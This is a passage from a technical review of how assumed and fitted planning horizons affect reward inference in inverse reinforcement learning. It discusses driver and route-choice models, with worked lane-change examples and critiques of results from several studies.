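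In the greedy explanation, an extreme case of a one-step horizon, the driver changes lane behind trucks because they enjoy doing so. Driver models exclude this explanation by allowing only a few features, and researchers can exclude the one with the reward's sign reversed by requiring that drivers dislike collisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Fixing the horizon at 0.5 or 5 seconds is also a normative assumption unless the recordings vary enough to test it.

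### How much damage a small error can do

A small error in the discount factor an observer assumes can cause a large error in the reward it infers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this by comparing reward functions according to how they rank all possible policies. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if their rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If the person uses one discount factor and the observer assumes another, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be, however close the two discount factors are.

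The reason is a change to the reward called potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward at every step, where *γ* is the person's discount factor. Over a whole course of action, each Φ term cancels with one from the following step, except for the one belonging to the starting state. Since every plan begins in the same state, the person's choices don't change. With a different discount factor *γ′*, the terms no longer cancel. What remains is (*γ* − *γ′*) times a discounted sum of future values of Φ. The difference between the discount factors may be tiny, but Φ can be as large as one likes, so the remainder can swamp the person's real preferences.

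*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same authors, found that none of the standard planning assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor. But a wrong noise level in a noisily rational model is harmless, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

These are worst-case results, because the theorem covers every possible reward function over a finite set of states, and a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the allowed rewards might remove the bad pairs. Driver models restrict them severely, since a weighted sum of five features can't reproduce an arbitrary Φ. In the truck example, where *s* is fixed, an error of one second changes *c* by a sixth of *s*, and a smaller error changes it less. Researchers have also recovered similar rewards from people's behaviour with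 and without a bounded horizon. The theorem shows that a close guess at the discount factor doesn't guarantee a good reward, but not that fitted driver weights are usually meaningless.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat a horizon as a kind of discounting that gives full weight to rewards up to step *n* and none afterwards. Any discounting that isn't exponential can make a person's preferences change as time passes. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the current step and the next two. At the start, the total for joining and exercising is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercise is immediate and the total is −16 + 15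 = −1, so the person goes home. They call a planner naive if it keeps choosing the best plan from the present moment without foreseeing such reversals. Receding-horizon planning is naive in this sense.

Skalse and Abate consider an observer who knows the person's planning rule and has unlimited data, but wants to predict what someone with the same reward would do under a different rule. They prove that this prediction can fail. Unless the two kinds of discounting agree over every delay that can occur, there are environments in which two rewards produce the same behaviour under one kind and different behaviour under the other. In the truck example, both plans contain the same speed loss for a driver with a 2-second horizon, so the advantage of changing lane is −6*c* whatever *s* is. The observer therefore can't infer *s* from this driver's choices, but needs it to predict what an 8-second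 planner would choose.

Their theorem guarantees only that some such environments exist. They also prove a version for nearly all environments, but it requires the two kinds of discounting to weigh the next step differently relative to the present one. Horizons of 3 and 8 seconds both give the next step full weight, so this version does not cover them.

### What short-sighted drivers reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the average effect of such errors in simulations where they knew the true reward. They simulated people with various biases, including short horizons, and inferred rewards from their behaviour. When they treated these people as noisily rational, the inference could be worse than keeping the initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond the horizon. An observer who assumes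 full foresight concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

When the observer knew the horizon, a driver's short-sightedness could make the reward easier to infer. Chan and colleagues tested this in a simulator like Sadigh's, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The driver wanted to merge into the right lane, where there were two slower cars, while keeping up speed. In one test, the observer had to identify which of four weights the driver placed on speed. In another, Levine and Koltun's method estimated all the reward weights.

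| Driver's horizon | Error in identifying the speed weight (a blind guess scores 1.39) | Similarity of fitted to true weights (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 s | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 0.7 s | 1.38 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of 0.7 seconds, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the speed weight was, so an observer could infer almost nothing about the weight from the behaviour. With a horizon of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, drivers with a high enough speed weight made the mistake of going off the road to overtake the front car, while the others merged, so an observer could tell a high weight from a low one.

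The test made inference easier because the observer knew the exact horizon and the search for the full set of weights started from the correct answer. The longest horizon was only 0.7 seconds, so the test included no drivers who looked several seconds ahead. A short horizon also does not always reveal more about the reward. In the truck example, a driver who always picks the better-scoring plan and has a horizon of 2 seconds or less stays put for every positive *c*, so the choice does not show how large *c* is.

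Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even confusing a short horizon with a low discount factor was better than ignoring short-sightedness. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern the worst case among all possible rewards, because Chan and colleagues averaged over small sets of candidate rewards, 64 in one family of tests and 4 in the driving test. A driver model with a handful of weights is closer to these simulations than to the worst case, although nobody can check the reward it infers against a real driver's true reward.

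### Fitting one reward to people with different horizons

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, infer one reward function from several experts who share it but have different, unknown discount factors. They first consider an observer who assumes the wrong discount factors. If the experts are noisily rational, their choices give a system of linear equations, one for each expert, state and action. The unknowns are the reward of each state and the long-run value each expert attaches to that state. With the wrong discount factors, the system may have no solution, in which case no reward explains the behaviour. Or the equations may determine a single reward, up to a constant, which may be false.

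A contradiction exposes the error, which would go unnoticed if the equations had a unique but false solution. Adding experts makes a contradiction more likely because each one adds more equations than unknowns.

Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms. In both, an outer search proposes a discount factor for each expert, and an inner calculation looks for one reward that fits all the experts. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new proposal based on how the earlier ones scored.

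Yao and colleagues' algorithm for experts who always take the best action first finds the states and actions where the reward can distinguish the experts. It then maximizes the smallest margin by which the experts' actions beat the alternatives there, with a penalty on large rewards. Yao and colleagues show that maximizing the total margin instead can assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently, though a shared reward can't explain their different behavior if their discount factors are the same.

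The other algorithm is for noisily rational experts. It searches for behaviour that matches each expert's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. When the discount factor is known, researchers usually solve this problem by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. Yao and colleagues prove that this method can fail when the discount factors are unknown, because the maximum-likelihood solution may not reproduce the experts' behaviour. Their proof uses a likelihood that gives later actions less weight, so the result does not apply directly to driver models fitted with all actions weighted equally.

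They tested the algorithms on three small artificial problems, each with three simulated experts. When they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, only the true combination allowed a reward that fitted all three experts. With two experts in the simplest problem, every combination fitted, each with its own unique reward, and about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. The algorithm for perfect experts ranked the experts correctly from short-sighted to far-sighted, although it did not recover their exact discount factors. Its rewards also worked well on new tasks.

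The method depends on the drivers sharing a reward. If one driver passes the truck and another stays behind it, the algorithms attribute the difference to how far ahead each one plans, although the second driver may just be more cautious. Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption when they let planning depth vary with the traffic, which is that one person's reward stays the same across decisions. But each of their planners also adds a learned terminal value. In the truck example, a 3-second planner with an accurate terminal value would behave like an 8-second planner, so a horizon estimated this way is not a strict limit on what the person takes into account.

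### The case for a deliberately short horizon

So far a wrong horizon has been a source of error. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one particular error, assuming a horizon shorter than the true one, often improves the result when data are limited. They mostly express horizons as discount factors. The expert's is *γ*₀ and the learner's is *γ*, which may be smaller. The learner infers a reward using *γ* and then plans with that same *γ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the value lost compared with the expert is at most

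[2*R*max / (1 − *γ*)²] · √[ln(|*S*||Π| / *δ*) / 2*N*] + *R*max(*γ*₀ − *γ*) / [(1 − *γ*₀)(1 − *γ*)].

Here *R*max is the largest possible reward per step, *N* the number of recorded actions, |*S*| the number of states and |Π| the number of policies the learner could learn.

The term with the square root is the error from estimating the reward with too little data. It shrinks as *N* grows and increases with *γ*, because a far-sighted learner can explain the same few actions by many different distant goals and may settle on one that fits the recordings but fails in other situations. The other term is the error from planning with too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as *γ* approaches *γ*₀. The best *γ* may therefore lie between 0 and *γ*₀.

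The formula supports the direction of this argument, but the bound is too loose to show where the best value of *γ* lies. If *γ*₀ is 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100*R*max, and at *γ* = 0.9 the second term alone is 90*R*max. Xu and colleagues also say that |Π| grows with *γ*, from a single policy at *γ* = 0. That is true only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action is immediately best in each state. Otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation applies, and a learner with *γ* = 0 can reproduce any policy. The data term still grows with *γ* because of the factor (1 − *γ*)², but the link between a short horizon and simple behaviour depends on restricting the candidate rewards.

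The experiments are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of artificial grid task, with ten random versions of each and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each amount of data, they tried 20 discount factors, fitted the reward to 80 per cent of the recorded actions, and chose the discount factor that best predicted the rest. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for two different IRL methods. With limited data, as the discount factor *γ* rose, the learner's action differed from the expert's in fewer states at first, then in steeply more.

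However, less data did not always favour a shorter horizon. With the smallest samples, the best discount factor was high, because a far-sighted learner could extend the data to neighbouring states. It dropped sharply as data increased, then later rose again. A shorter horizon may also help less in driver models, because one of the two methods gave every state its own reward, which leaves far more room for overfitting than five weights do.

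Xu and colleagues scored their learners by how often they chose the expert's action, and did not check whether they had found the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where the reward is only a means of reproducing behaviour, from learning what a person wants. In the truck table, the fit with a 3-second horizon and a negative *c* imitates the far-sighted driver perfectly behind the truck, but its reward does not match what that driver wants. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence about either the horizon or the reward. Kim and colleagues cite a similar case from route prediction, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) found that models planning ten steps ahead predicted people's routes at least as well as models planning without limit.

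Imitation may be enough for an autonomous car that only needs to predict whether the next driver will brake. But the learner has found a reward together with a horizon, and the evidence supports its predictions only when the two are used together.

### Costs that suit a short-sighted planner

In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) started with the true costs and asked which costs a short-horizon planner should use in order to drive well. Their autonomous car planned 5 steps ahead in tasks of 15 or 20 steps. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds, as in Chan and colleagues' simulator, the horizon would be 0.5 seconds and the tasks would last 1.5 or 2 seconds.

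An optimisation program proposed a set of weights, the car drove the whole task with them, replanning at every step, and the program scored the result by the true costs. It repeated this for 85 sets and kept the best one.

One of their tasks is much like the truck example. The car is behind a slower car, and changing lane would lower the total cost of the task. With the true costs, the planner counts the cost of crossing the lane line but too little of the later gain in speed, so the car slows down and stays in its lane. The search found weights that made the car change lane and reduced the true cost by 86 per cent. These weights penalised the car for staying in the centre of its lane, although the true costs did not favour either lane. Adding a learned terminal value to the true costs reduced the true cost by 60 per cent, and adding it to the new weights reduced it by 80 per cent.

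In another task, the car has to slow down and let a human driver pass before it can move right. The planner missed this option because it searched only for small improvements to its plan. The best weights penalized collisions less and distance from the right lane more, and cut the true cost by 24 per cent. In a third task, a slow driver ahead is about to choose a lane. The planner with the true costs braked and picked a lane too early because it did not account for its ability to replan later. New weights made it wait and keep its speed, which cut the true cost by 49 per cent.

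In the first two tasks, new weights found from a single starting position also worked from other starting positions. In the third, the weights had to be found using more than five starting positions, and with fewer they often did worse than the true weights.

Inverse reinforcement learning may unintentionally carry out much the same search when it is used to model human drivers. If drivers plan over a longer horizon than the model uses, the weights that best reproduce their driving will be those that make a short-horizon planner act like a long-horizon one. These weights combine the drivers' preferences with corrections for the planner's short horizon. A low collision weight could then come from the correction, as it did in the task where the car had to let someone pass, rather than from indifference to crashing.

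Removing the correction afterwards would be hard. *ZipDrift* (2026), a paper on learning costs for short-horizon planners, shows that several quite different corrections can be best for the same situation. Averaging them can produce plans that are impossible or end in a collision. In earlier work that the paper describes, the correction also depends on the situation, so there may be no single adjustment to subtract.

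An inferred reward is therefore safest in a planner with the horizon used to fit it. The far-sighted driver, with *s* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and a horizon of 8 seconds, prefers to change lane when the truck causes more than half a unit of speed loss per second. A model with a 3-second horizon reproduces that behaviour behind every truck if *s* is 6. If an engineer then extends the model's horizon to 8 seconds without changing the weights, it predicts a lane change whenever the truck causes more than a twelfth of a unit. The predictions are worse even though the horizon is now correct, so anyone who lengthens the horizon of a driver model has to refit its weights.

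## Estimating how far ahead people plan

Researchers can fit the planning horizon to recordings of people's behavior instead of assuming it. A fitted horizon may predict people's actions well even if it doesn't match how far ahead they plan. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a fitted discount factor predicted the experts' actions better than the true one did.

Some researchers fit one planning horizon for everybody, and others fit one per person. The most flexible models let the horizon change from moment to moment.

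### One horizon for everybody

The largest study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), fitted a reward function for route choice to 110 million trips. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn, so a ten-step horizon covers ten road segments and has no fixed duration.

Their method, receding-horizon inverse planning, treats the traveller as noisily rational for the first *H* steps and as a perfect planner after that. For a given destination, it works as follows.

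1. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the best route from every segment to the destination under the current reward. The total reward of that route is the segment's starting value, *v*⁰.
2. The program then updates the values *H* times. At each update, the score of a turn is *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *v*(*s′*), where *s′* is the segment it leads to, and the new value of a segment is *v*(*s*) = log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the possible turns.
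3. The modelled traveller picks turns with probability proportional to exp *Q* for *H* steps and then follows the best route to the end.
4. The program compares the segments this traveller uses with those in the recorded trip, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer.

To illustrate the effect of *H*, consider a hypothetical junction where turning left leads to one route with a total reward of −5, and turning right leads to a fork with two routes, each worth −5. With *H* = 1, only the best route after each turn counts, so the traveller is equally likely to go left or right. With *H* = 2, both routes beyond the fork count, so the traveller turns right two times out of three. In both cases, the traveller considers the total reward of each route through to the end of the trip.

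Several older methods are special cases, which allows a comparison of different values of *H*. The table shows how often routes predicted with the most flexible reward function exactly matched the recorded routes in nine test cities.

| Noisily rational steps | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect planner throughout) | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Limited number, then perfect planning | 50.3% | 55.6% |
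| Unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

When Barnes and colleagues varied the horizon *H*, ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the standard unlimited method. They suggest that people may consider all the routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. However, the differences are small, and they use a significance threshold of p < 0.122, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Most of the improvement comes from allowing any noise at all. The form of the reward function also matters much more than the horizon. Replacing a simple weighted sum with the most flexible version raised driving accuracy from 45.5 to 50.3 per cent.

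The modelled traveller adds up reward all the way to the destination whatever *H* is, so the result also doesn't show that people ignore what lies more than ten segments ahead. The earlier model in MacGlashan and Littman (2015) counted no reward beyond the horizon. Barnes and colleagues always predict the best complete route under the fitted reward, so the horizon affects these accuracy figures only through the reward that the fit produces. People also made the recorded trips with the app's navigation switched on, so their routes may partly reflect the app's suggestions rather than their own planning.

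### One discount factor per person

Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, give every person in a scene their own discount factor. They model the scene as a game in which agent *i* tries to minimise

*J*ᵢ = Σ (*γ*ᵢ)ᵗ *C*ᵢ(*t*), for *t* = 1 to *T*,

where *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the agent's cost at step *t*, *γ*ᵢ is the discount factor, and *T* is the length of the game, which is the same for everyone. The costs cover distance from a goal, control effort and closeness to others, and cars also pay for straying from the centre of their lane. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Because finding a full equilibrium is intractable, Armstrong and colleagues look for plans that no small change would improve.

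The estimation starts from noisy measurements of where everyone went.

1. The program guesses each agent's discount factor and the unknown parts of its costs, such as its goal.
2. It solves the game for those values, which gives a predicted path for every agent.
3. It measures the squared difference between the predicted and observed paths, giving less weight to noisier measurements.
4. It calculates how the solution would move if each unknown changed slightly. It gets this by differentiating the equations that define the solution, so it doesn't have to solve a new game for every unknown.
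5. It adjusts the unknowns to reduce the difference and solves the game again, for up to 500 rounds.

A discount factor can be converted into a time in seconds only if the step length is known. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a cost loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps, which is 0.7 seconds with steps of 0.1 seconds and 1.6 seconds with steps of 0.24 seconds. Armstrong and colleagues use both step lengths.

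Their main test on real behaviour uses a scene of about 6.5 seconds, filmed by a drone at an intersection in Aachen, Germany, and divided into 28 time steps. Two pedestrians are crossing, one car is waiting to turn, and a second car behind it is trying to go straight on. They added different amounts of random noise to the positions, fitted the game to each noisy version, and compared the results with a baseline that fixes every discount factor at 1. Across their experiments, fitting the discount factors reduced the average error in the paths by more than 33 per cent.

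The baseline has fewer unknowns to fit, so some of this gain could come from extra flexibility rather than from modeling foresight. All the noisy versions come from one encounter between four people. Both methods made errors even without added noise. Armstrong and colleagues attribute these errors to differences between the game and real decisions, such as the game's assumption that everyone settles on a whole plan at the start. A fitted discount factor may compensate for some of those differences.

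Armstrong and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where they knew the true discount factors. Two short-sighted delivery robots crossed paths at a crosswalk in a game lasting 2.5 seconds. In one representative trial, the method recovered the discount factor to within 0.3 per cent. But when they tried many pairs of discount factors, the predicted paths hardly changed as long as both values were similar and above about 0.5. In such a symmetrical encounter, the paths show whether one agent is more far-sighted than the other, but not how far-sighted they both are. To get a single estimate, Armstrong and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled both discount factors towards 1.

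### Why a cut-off differs from a discount

Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce a true horizon, because discounting never reduces the weight of a later reward to zero.

The difference affects behaviour when the stakes vary. Suppose a driver has one chance to change lanes, at a cost of 1 unit, before reaching a hazard ahead in the current lane. One driver has a horizon of 3 seconds and doesn't discount. Another has no horizon but halves the weight of a cost for every second of delay. The table shows how close the hazard has to be at the moment of choice for each driver to change lanes.

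| Cost of the hazard | 3-second horizon | Discount factor of 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 3 s away | Less than 1 s away |
| 8 | Less than 3 s away | Less than 3 s away |
| 64 | Less than 3 s away | Less than 6 s away |

If every hazard in the recordings has a penalty of 8, the two drivers behave identically, and either model fits perfectly. The driver who discounts moves over earlier for a worse hazard, but the driver with a horizon does not, however bad the hazard is. The recordings therefore need to include both mild and severe hazards at a range of distances to distinguish the two models.

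### A depth that changes with the situation

In *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, Ozkan and Ma let the planning horizon vary between 2, 3 and 4 seconds. They recorded one person following another car in a simulator, 30 times in each of nine scenarios. They then cut the recordings into 12-second segments and chose one of the three horizons for each. The mix of horizons differed between scenarios, which they interpret as evidence that drivers' mental resources vary over time.

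This is weak evidence. In the illustrated segment, the fits for all three horizons came close to the recorded speeds, and the paper doesn't report how well a model with one fixed horizon would have predicted the same driver. The comparison between horizons may also be uneven, because the predicted car returns to its recorded state at the start of every planning window, which happens six times in a segment for the 2-second horizon but only three times for the 4-second one. When predicting, the finished model draws a horizon at random from the fitted mix, regardless of what is happening on the road.

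Kim and colleagues make the depth depend on the situation. They build on adversarial IRL, in which two parts of a program train against each other. A policy produces artificial behaviour, and a classifier tries to tell it from the recorded behaviour. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the person as

*D* = exp *r*(*s*, *a*) / [exp *r*(*s*, *a*) + *π*(*a*|*s*)],

where *r* is the reward being learned and *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Training the classifier raises the reward of actions that the person takes more often than the policy does. The policy then learns to earn more of the new reward, which makes its behaviour more like the person's. The standard version of the method plans without a horizon.

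The new version has four policies for each participant, all trained on the same reward. In the highway task, they add up reward over horizons of 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds. Each policy also has a critic, a small neural network that estimates the value of a state. The critic supplies a terminal value for reward beyond the horizon.

Standard adversarial IRL also learns a potential-shaping term. Kim and colleagues removed it because, over a limited window, it would have added a hidden value for the final state to the shared reward.

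During training, all four policies count equally. Kim and colleagues then freeze them and fit a router, another small network that gives each policy a weight depending on the state:

*π*(*a*|*s*) = Σ *p*(*h*|*s*) *π*ʰ(*a*|*s*).

Here *π*ʰ is the policy with depth *h* and *p*(*h*|*s*) is its weight. The router learns the weights that make the participant's recorded actions most probable. If a participant acts like the 4.8-second policy when a car is near and like the 2.4-second policy on an open road, the router's weights will indicate deeper planning near cars.

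Because the policies learn partly from critics, "depth" here is a looser measure than a horizon. It determines how much a policy learns from rewards it actually collected and how much from the critic's estimate. The explicit sum also discounts rewards by about 6 per cent per step, so rewards between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead, the range that separates the shallowest policy from the deepest, count between half and a quarter as much as an immediate reward.

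### How well the mixture predicts people

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two computer games. In one, 52 people walked a character across several roads within 30 seconds. The policies had planning horizons of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. A step lasts 0.1 seconds when the character stands still and 0.4 seconds when it moves, so ten steps take 1 to 4 seconds.

In the other game, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway among 35 other cars. The score rose with the square of the player's speed, so the game rewarded risks that most drivers would avoid, and 72 per cent of the episodes ended in a collision.

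The table gives results for episodes that Kim and colleagues kept out of the fit. Accuracy is how often the person took the model's most probable action. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the person's action, so lower is better. Behaviour cloning learns which action a person takes in each state, without any reward or planning.

| Model | Depth on the highway | Accuracy, pedestrians | Accuracy, highway | Log loss, highway |
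|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | Unlimited | 0.549 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One of the four policies | 2.4 s | 0.610 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Four policies, weights fixed within an episode | 2.4 to 4.8 s | 0.617 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| Four policies, weights set by the router | 2.4 to 4.8 s | 0.647 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | None | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.62 |

The router's mixture predicts people better than the other methods that learn a reward, but behaviour cloning beats it in both games. Accuracy is a poor measure on the highway, because participants pressed nothing in 79.4 per cent of the test steps. A program that always predicted "no action" would score 0.794, the same as behaviour cloning. The mixture also does poorly on log loss, since a program that ignored the road and gave each action its average frequency would have a log loss of about 0.77, roughly half that of the mixture.

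The reward-based models reproduced how episodes end better than behaviour cloning did. When the models drove in the game, the crash rate of the router's mixture differed from the participant's by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for behaviour cloning. Standard adversarial IRL did about as well, at 16 points, so this advantage doesn't depend on limiting planning depth.

Much of the gain over the standard method also doesn't require knowing when people plan deeply. In one highway training run, standard adversarial IRL had an accuracy of 0.624 and the router's mixture had 0.720. Weighting the four policies equally at all times gave 0.688, two-thirds of the improvement. Averaging several policies may help whatever their depths are. Testing a mixture of four policies with the same depth would measure this benefit, but Kim and colleagues didn't include such a baseline.

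### The reward hardly changed

On the highway, the bounded and unbounded methods learned similar rewards, although a wrong horizon can badly distort the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues compared the two rewards for each participant across states and actions and found an average correlation of 0.86. When they repeated the training with different random numbers, the agreement between runs was 0.87 to 0.88 for the bounded method and 0.83 for the unbounded one. Changing the assumed depth therefore altered the reward about as much as rerunning the same method. In this task, the horizon affected the predicted actions more than the reward.

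In the pedestrian game, the assumption had a slightly larger effect. The rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.80 between runs of the bounded method and 0.85 between runs of the standard one.

Two features of the design probably helped keep the rewards similar. The critics estimate the value of later events, so even the shallowest policy takes some account of them, and the reward has less to compensate for. All versions of adversarial IRL also received the same hand-set collision penalty during training. With a strict horizon of 0.2 or 0.5 seconds and no such penalty, the reward would have to compensate for more. Highly correlated rewards can also still differ in one important trade-off, such as speed against closeness.

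The pedestrian game shows that a policy can favour an action with a lower immediate reward than the alternative. Kim and colleagues sorted the states into ten groups, by whether the character was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In all ten, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting. But participants waited more often than they moved forward in six of the groups, and the fitted policy did so in four. A person who would rather move forward can still wait at the kerb because stepping out would lead to a collision. A model that learned only from the immediate reward would not account for this waiting.

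### Planning depth near other cars

Drivers may change how far ahead they look when another car is nearby. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that drivers may focus on the near term on a clear highway and look further ahead when merging or in heavy traffic. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a nearby vehicle as a depth shift, which is the average planning depth when a vehicle is near minus the average when none is.

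On the highway, the shift was in the suggested direction but small, averaging 0.69 steps (0.14 seconds) and ranging from 0.07 to 0.22 seconds across three training runs. In the pedestrian game, the shift was in the opposite direction, and depth fell by about 0.4 steps near a vehicle.

The differences between individual drivers were hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues ranked the participants by depth shift in each training run and compared the rankings. The correlation between runs was only 0.17 to 0.28, depending on how long they trained the router. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time. So which drivers appear to look further ahead near other cars depends heavily on the random numbers used in training. In the pedestrian game, the correlation was about 0.5.

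The method can also produce an apparent shift where there is none. Kim and colleagues generated artificial highway driving with the same mix of depths in every situation and fitted a new router to it. The typical shift was 0.43 steps (0.09 seconds), compared with 0.97 steps (0.19 seconds) in the routers fitted to people. These figures ignore the direction of the shift, so they are larger than the average across drivers.

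Comparisons with questionnaires give the estimates some support. Drivers who scored higher on motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, had a larger depth shift (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for their scores in the game). Artificial drivers with a constant mix of depths did not show this pattern. In the pedestrian game, more anxious people had less variable depth (correlation −0.30), but artificial pedestrians whose depth never responded to the situation gave nearly the same result (−0.24). The correlation with anxiety also tended to strengthen as Kim and colleagues trained the router for longer, while the router's predictions of new episodes got worse.

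The set of possible depths also limits the estimates. Kim and colleagues chose the highway range after trying three participants. They note that on real roads, drivers' shortest time to collision when braking averages 2.5 to 6.4 seconds, depending on the group. These times show when drivers act, but drivers may start planning earlier. In the game, cars appear only within 105 distance units. A participant at the top speed of 120 units per second would first see a car travelling at 40 units per second 1.3 seconds before hitting it, so they could not plan around it 2.4 seconds ahead. The router must still assign such moments a depth of at least 2.4 seconds.

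### What else can look like foresight

The router gives weight to whichever policy best matches a person's actions, regardless of why it matches. Kim and colleagues found that the deeper policies brake more and accelerate less on the highway. In the pedestrian game, the deeper policies wait less and step back or sideways more when a vehicle is near. If people brake near cars on the highway and stand still near them in the pedestrian game, the router will give more weight to deeper policies on the highway and to shallower ones in the pedestrian game. This could explain the opposite shifts without any change in how far ahead people look. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose choices become more random near a vehicle could also produce a shift in estimated depth while planning at a constant depth.

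Errors in the features can have the same effect. Suppose a driver dislikes being less than 10 metres from the car ahead and plans 2 seconds ahead, assuming that both cars keep their speed. With a gap of *g* metres, closing at *v* metres per second, the driver brakes when

*g* − 2*v* < 10.

Another driver doesn't plan at all but dislikes it when the gap will shrink to 10 metres in under 2 seconds, something a person can judge from how fast the car ahead seems to grow. This driver brakes when

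(*g* − 10)/*v* < 2,

which is the same condition. If the model's only feature is the present gap, it can match the second driver only with a horizon of 2 seconds, and the fit will report foresight that the driver doesn't have. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the two drivers behave identically at every gap and closing speed.

Errors in a model's predictions can also make a driver look short-sighted. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) describes a receding-horizon driver model that assumes other road users take no further action after the current step. It recommends a horizon of many steps but warns against a very long one, because the plan would then depend mostly on a period when that assumption is doubtful. If researchers fitted the horizon of such a model to a driver who looks far ahead and predicts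 other cars well, a short horizon might fit best because the model's long-range predictions are bad.

The reward can also absorb errors if it is flexible enough. Barnes and colleagues let the reward of every road segment vary separately. Their map wrongly listed a route on one Nottingham street as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The fit gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistake. This error is easy to recognise because the reward is implausible as a driver's preference, but an error that ends up in the horizon is much harder to recognise.

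### Changing how far ahead a person can plan

An experiment could separate planning from these other explanations by changing how deeply the same person can plan while keeping the road and rewards the same. Kim and colleagues propose using time pressure, which reduced planning depth in an earlier laboratory task. In a driving game, for example, the screen could freeze before some decisions to give participants time to think, and keep moving before others.

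In the braking example, time pressure should shorten the first driver's horizon, so that they brake later. The second driver reacts to something visible on the screen and should brake at the same point as before, provided they have enough time to see it. Researchers could fit one reward to both conditions and let only the planning depth differ between them. They could then check whether this model predicts new episodes better than models in which only the noise or only the reward differs.

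Time pressure may also make people more careless, so researchers need situations that let them distinguish a shorter horizon from more random choices, for example by varying how soon a manoeuvre benefits the driver. If time pressure cuts a driver's horizon from 4 seconds to 2, the driver should still make lane changes that bring a benefit within 1 second but stop making those that bring one only after 3. A driver who has only become more erratic should make more mistakes with both kinds of lane change.

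Habits also make it harder to estimate how far ahead people plan. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a particular key for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. When people had to respond quickly, the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. An experienced driver under time pressure may likewise fall back on a habit instead of planning over a shorter period, and a habit formed through years of driving can look like planning far ahead.

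Practice may change planning depth even without time pressure. A theoretical model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that people search less deeply as they gain experience, because their learned values become accurate enough to make further search less worthwhile. Since this change should be gradual, an experiment would have to alternate the hurried and unhurried conditions throughout so that practice affects both equally. It would also have to include some situations that are new to the participants, where they cannot rely on habit.

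## Planning a car's actions around the predicted response

Sadigh and colleagues choose the car's actions by nesting one planning problem inside another. For each candidate plan, the software works out the driver's best response and then scores the plan by the resulting outcome for the car.

### The nested problem and its gradient

As before, *s*₀ is the present joint state, *q* is the car's plan and *u* is the driver's plan. Let *R*ᴴ be the driver's total reward over the horizon, with its weights already fitted, and *R*ᴬ the car's. The driver's best response to *q* is

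*u*\*(*q*) = the *u* that maximises *R*ᴴ(*s*₀, *q*, *u*),

and the car's best plan is

*q*\* = the *q* that maximises *R*ᴬ(*s*₀, *q*, *u*\*(*q*)).

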